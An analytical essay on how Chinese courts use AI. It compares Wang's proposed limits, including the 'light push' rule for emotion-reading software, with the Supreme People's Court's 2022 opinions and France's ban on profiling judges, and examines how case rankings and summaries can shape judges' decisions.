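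For an article published in 2020, Benjamin Chen and Zhiyu Li of Durham Law School surveyed about 1,000 internet users in China and interviewed more than 100 people there who were seeking legal aid, approaching them as they entered or left clinics. More than half of the internet users had heard of the public judgments website. Chen and Li asked the legal-aid seekers how far they trusted algorithmic predictions. If an algorithm's prediction differed from a human expert's, most would believe the human, partly because a lawyer could talk with them and see the whole dispute. A minority preferred the algorithm because it cost less or because they thought it was free of human prejudice.

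The result is a reason not to assume that technology impresses everyone, but it provides little evidence about rulings. People at a legal-aid clinic have already sought human help, and the interviews compared machines mainly with lawyers rather than judges. The study also came before courts began using large language models. A closer test would give people the same judgment, tell some of them that AI had drafted the reasons, and ask everyone, especially those on the losing side, whether they accepted it.

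Li also told Judicature International that seemingly scientific analysis can make people more willing to accept an outcome even when it isn't more accurate. Court lobbies in China have terminals that give people a percentage chance of winning and list the costs of continuing, and many of these machines steer users towards mediation. A court might therefore gain undeserved authority from such software. Outsiders can check whether similar cases end similarly only if they can read the judgments. After a trafficking case in Xuzhou caused public anger, people searched the judgments website for similar cases and found how light the sentences had been. Chen recalled that the site then went down, and that those judgments were gone when it came back.

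## The limits Wang proposes, compared with China's rules

Outsiders who can neither read the judgments nor inspect the software depend on limits that courts accept in advance. Papagianneas, who reviewed 55 Chinese articles on smart courts, reports the risks that Wang described in the 2019 article but no remedies. A summary of Wang's work sets out only one limit, which concerns software that reads emotions.

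### Wang's warnings

Wang accepts that basic digitisation can make courts faster and that automation can make their rulings more consistent. Wang is more worried about big-data analysis and algorithms, because they could weaken qualities inherent to courts. Another concern is that reform could be reduced to a technical problem, with officials adopting new software when they should be changing an institution. Wang sees technology as at most a means to fairness, and thinks a feature that helps in one setting can do harm in another. Papagianneas also counts Wang among the scholars who worry about black boxes, since a learning algorithm can change until its own developers no longer know exactly how it works.

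Many of the other scholars in the review were more optimistic, and one wrote that "judicial efficiency is judicial justice in a sense". Papagianneas sides with Wang on this point and cites Xin He and Ethan Michelson, who both found in their research on Chinese divorce cases that courts' concern with efficiency perpetuated discriminatory outcomes.

Wang also expected power to shift inside the courts. If technical knowledge came to matter more than legal knowledge, judges who were good with the software could gain authority over colleagues who knew more law. Language models have made part of this less likely, since a judge can now instruct the software in ordinary Chinese. But someone still has to decide what the software does. In Shenzhen, the judges assigned to the project helped shape the drafts that their colleagues now revise.

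The following rules are inferences from these warnings, and Wang may have proposed milder or quite different ones. Court leaders would have to consider changing staffing or procedure before buying software for the same problem, and measure fairness separately from speed. Legally trained staff would make the final decisions about a tool's design, and courts would not let an algorithm influence a ruling if nobody could explain it.

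### Software that reads emotions

Affective computing is technology that infers emotions from signs such as voice, facial expression and posture. In *The Application Dilemma and Legal regulation of Affective Computing*, a talk summarised by Tsinghua University, Wang noted its use in fields from healthcare to law enforcement and found that China lacked a good legal structure for it. Wang classed its hazards as legal, ethical or technological and proposed regulating it in two steps. Every application would first have to meet a bottom-line rule, which Wang defined by the limit of a "light push". Regulators would then treat the applications that met it according to their risk.

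"Light push" is probably a literal translation of 轻推, the Chinese term for a nudge, which steers people's choices but leaves them free to choose otherwise. On that reading, the rule would forbid whoever builds or runs the software from pushing people so hard that they lose a real choice. The rule would suit the emotionally responsive legal robots that Wang discussed in 2019. Under it, a robot could detect that a user was anxious, speak more gently and mention mediation, but could not exploit the anxiety to press the user into a settlement.

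The rule works less well in a courtroom, a setting that the summary does not cover. Suppose a program tells a judge that a defendant's face shows no remorse. The judge is free to disregard this, so it is only a nudge. But the defendant had no choice about the reading and may get a longer sentence because of it. The rule protects the person the software steers, in this case the judge, and does little for the defendant. A court would need a further rule, perhaps a ban on using these readings as evidence of remorse or honesty. Wang's second step could supply one if it put criminal trials at the highest level of risk.

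### The Supreme People's Court's rules

The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinions bar AI from deciding cases, leave responsibility with the people who try them, and allow a system's results to serve only as a reference. Every user may decline AI assistance and stop using a tool at any time.

Zhang Jun's work report to the national legislature in March 2026 kept AI's "assistive" role and stated more bluntly that only judges can bear responsibility, as Caixin reported. In 2022 the court had told lower courts to keep widening the range of uses and to strive for breakthroughs, whereas Zhang wanted work on AI-assisted trial systems to proceed steadily and prudently. Liu Guixiang, a judge of the same court, had already warned of bias, lack of transparency and privacy leaks, according to Yoo (2025), in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*.

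Wang and the court agree that technology should serve judging. The opinions also partly address Wang's worry about technical knowledge, since they formally allow a judge who knows the law but dislikes the software to work without it. Wang goes further on the purpose of reform. The court set targets for 2025 and 2030 and listed uses from evidence review to assessing a party's prospects in a lawsuit, but it gave no test for when a court should change an institution instead of installing software. The overlap is not evidence that Wang influenced the rules, because Papagianneas found similar worries in the work of many Chinese scholars.

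The court's rules on black boxes are more specific than anything Papagianneas reports from Wang. Developers must ensure that a system's handling of data and the logic behind its suggestions can be explained, tested and verified. When a court starts to use a product, it must come with a plain account of its functions, performance and limits. However, the opinions assign the reviewing to the "relevant responsible bodies" and give the parties no right to see or contest a system's output in their own case. A company could comply by opening its system to the court, even if the defendant learned nothing about it.

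The right to decline also has a gap, because it covers the use of a tool but not supervision. The court lists deviation warnings among the tools of judicial management, and it allows supervisors as well as judges to use a system's results as a reference. The judge in the misappropriation example could therefore refuse the advice and still face the alert. Fan also finds pressure to standardise in the way courts assess their judges, so a refusal could hurt a judge later even if nobody interferes in the case. For the right to work in practice, a court would have to keep refusals out of performance assessments and send the first alert only to the judge.

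The opinions set no penalty for a court that ignores any of their rules, and they state no remedy for a judge whose superior insists on using the software. They do call for ethics committees, compliance reviews, security assessments and ways to investigate who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### France's ban on profiling judges

Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform forbids people to evaluate, analyse or predict how judges or court clerks work by reusing data that identify them. Offenders face up to five years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *France bans publishing of judicial analytics and prompts criminal penalty*. The same reform gave the public free electronic access to court decisions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges’ Decisions*. A French company may therefore publish how often courts award compensation for unfair dismissal, but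 not how often a named judge does.

One aim of France's ban on analytics about judges was to limit forum-shopping, in which litigants look for the court most likely to favour them. Another was to protect judges' privacy, although Ghosh (2019), in *French Law Criminalizing Data Analytics of Judicial Decision Making*, thought that more was at stake than privacy and reputation. Chivot (2019), in *French Law Banning Analytics About Judges Restricts Legitimate Use of Public Data*, called the ban a clear loss for transparency. The ban's supporters argued that statistics might reveal troubling patterns in how certain judges behave, but those are the patterns the public has most reason to want to know about.

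A ban could prevent research like Wu Yuhao's study of sentencing in Beijing, because Wu could find the outliers only by linking judgments to individual judges. The French wording appears to forbid such a study, even if the researcher publishes no names.

Chinese practice is nearly the opposite of French practice, since court leaders monitor individual judges closely while outsiders see less than they once did. If China copied the French ban only for outside researchers and companies, the internal monitoring would continue and outsiders would lose one of their few ways to check it. Reports of Wang's work do not record whether Wang would copy the ban, although Wang's research base would have had a direct stake in it.

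### When assistance shapes the decision

The rule that AI may assist but not decide depends on people being able to tell assisting from deciding. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, doubt that a line between clerical work and judgment is enough. Sorting cases, ranking similar judgments and summarising evidence affect the order in which a judge sees information and how the judge understands the case, even though these tasks look like mere help.

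Suppose a search finds 40 earlier cases of misappropriation. In 20 of them the sentence was 10 months, and in the other 20 it was 18, so the average is 14. The judge has time to read five. If the program ranks the cases by the amount taken, and the top five all have 10-month sentences, the judge will probably conclude that 10 months is normal. The ranking has then influenced the decision, even though the software proposed no sentence and the judge decided alone.

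The 2022 opinions are vulnerable to this objection because the court lists sorting cases into simple and complex ones as a clerical task, alongside filling in case details and archiving files. Courts usually spend less time on cases sorted as simple, so a sorting error can deprive a party of the closer look that would have exposed a mistake.

Chen and Xu would limit AI according to how a court uses its output and what legal effect that output has. AI could search, summarise, warn of risks and propose options, even on questions of fact and law. It could not be the only or the decisive basis for a ruling, and a person would have to review any output that materially affected someone's rights. The judge would have to understand the basis for the output, check the key facts and rules, and be able to reject it. Signing the machine's conclusion would not count as review. The parties would also be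 able to find out about the technology that influenced the ruling and challenge it, which the 2022 opinions do not guarantee.

Real review takes time, however, and Shenzhen's judges close an average of 744 cases each, or about three every working day. A judge who reread each file to check its summary would lose most of the time the software saved. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer whose views Caixin reported, still wants judges to go through the details of a case themselves and not rely on AI summaries alone.

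Courts could compromise by checking a sample. A judge in Shenzhen who read the full file in one case out of 20 would check about 37 cases a year. Suppose 2% of summaries leave out an important fact. The judge would then find fewer than one omission a year on average, and might decide that the summaries were safe. A hundred judges who pooled their results would find about 74, enough to show what sort of fact the software tends to leave out. A court could also show the summary to both sides before the hearing, which would take less work, since the parties know the case and have every reason to notice what is missing.

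Wang's "light push" rule would not meet the objection even if it applied to court software in general, and the Tsinghua summary does not present it that way. A ranking is a typical nudge because it changes what the judge reads first but leaves the other cases available. The rule might prevent an alert that forces a judge to answer to a superior, but it would allow a misleading list of cases.

Wang's second step, regulation by level of risk, is more promising. Chen and Xu also want courts to grade systems by use and impact. They note that the European Union's AI Act treats judicial systems as high-risk, although its risk management and human oversight duties for such systems apply only from December 2027. Wang's version could cover rankings and summaries if it classed them by their effect on the case and required someone to check them. The summary of Wang's talk does not give the risk levels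 or the duties attached to each.

The 2019 article's warning about technical knowledge comes closer to Chen and Xu's point, since the people who design a ranking largely determine what a busy judge will know about earlier cases. To turn that warning into a limit, a court would have to let judges and parties find out how the ranking works and correct it.
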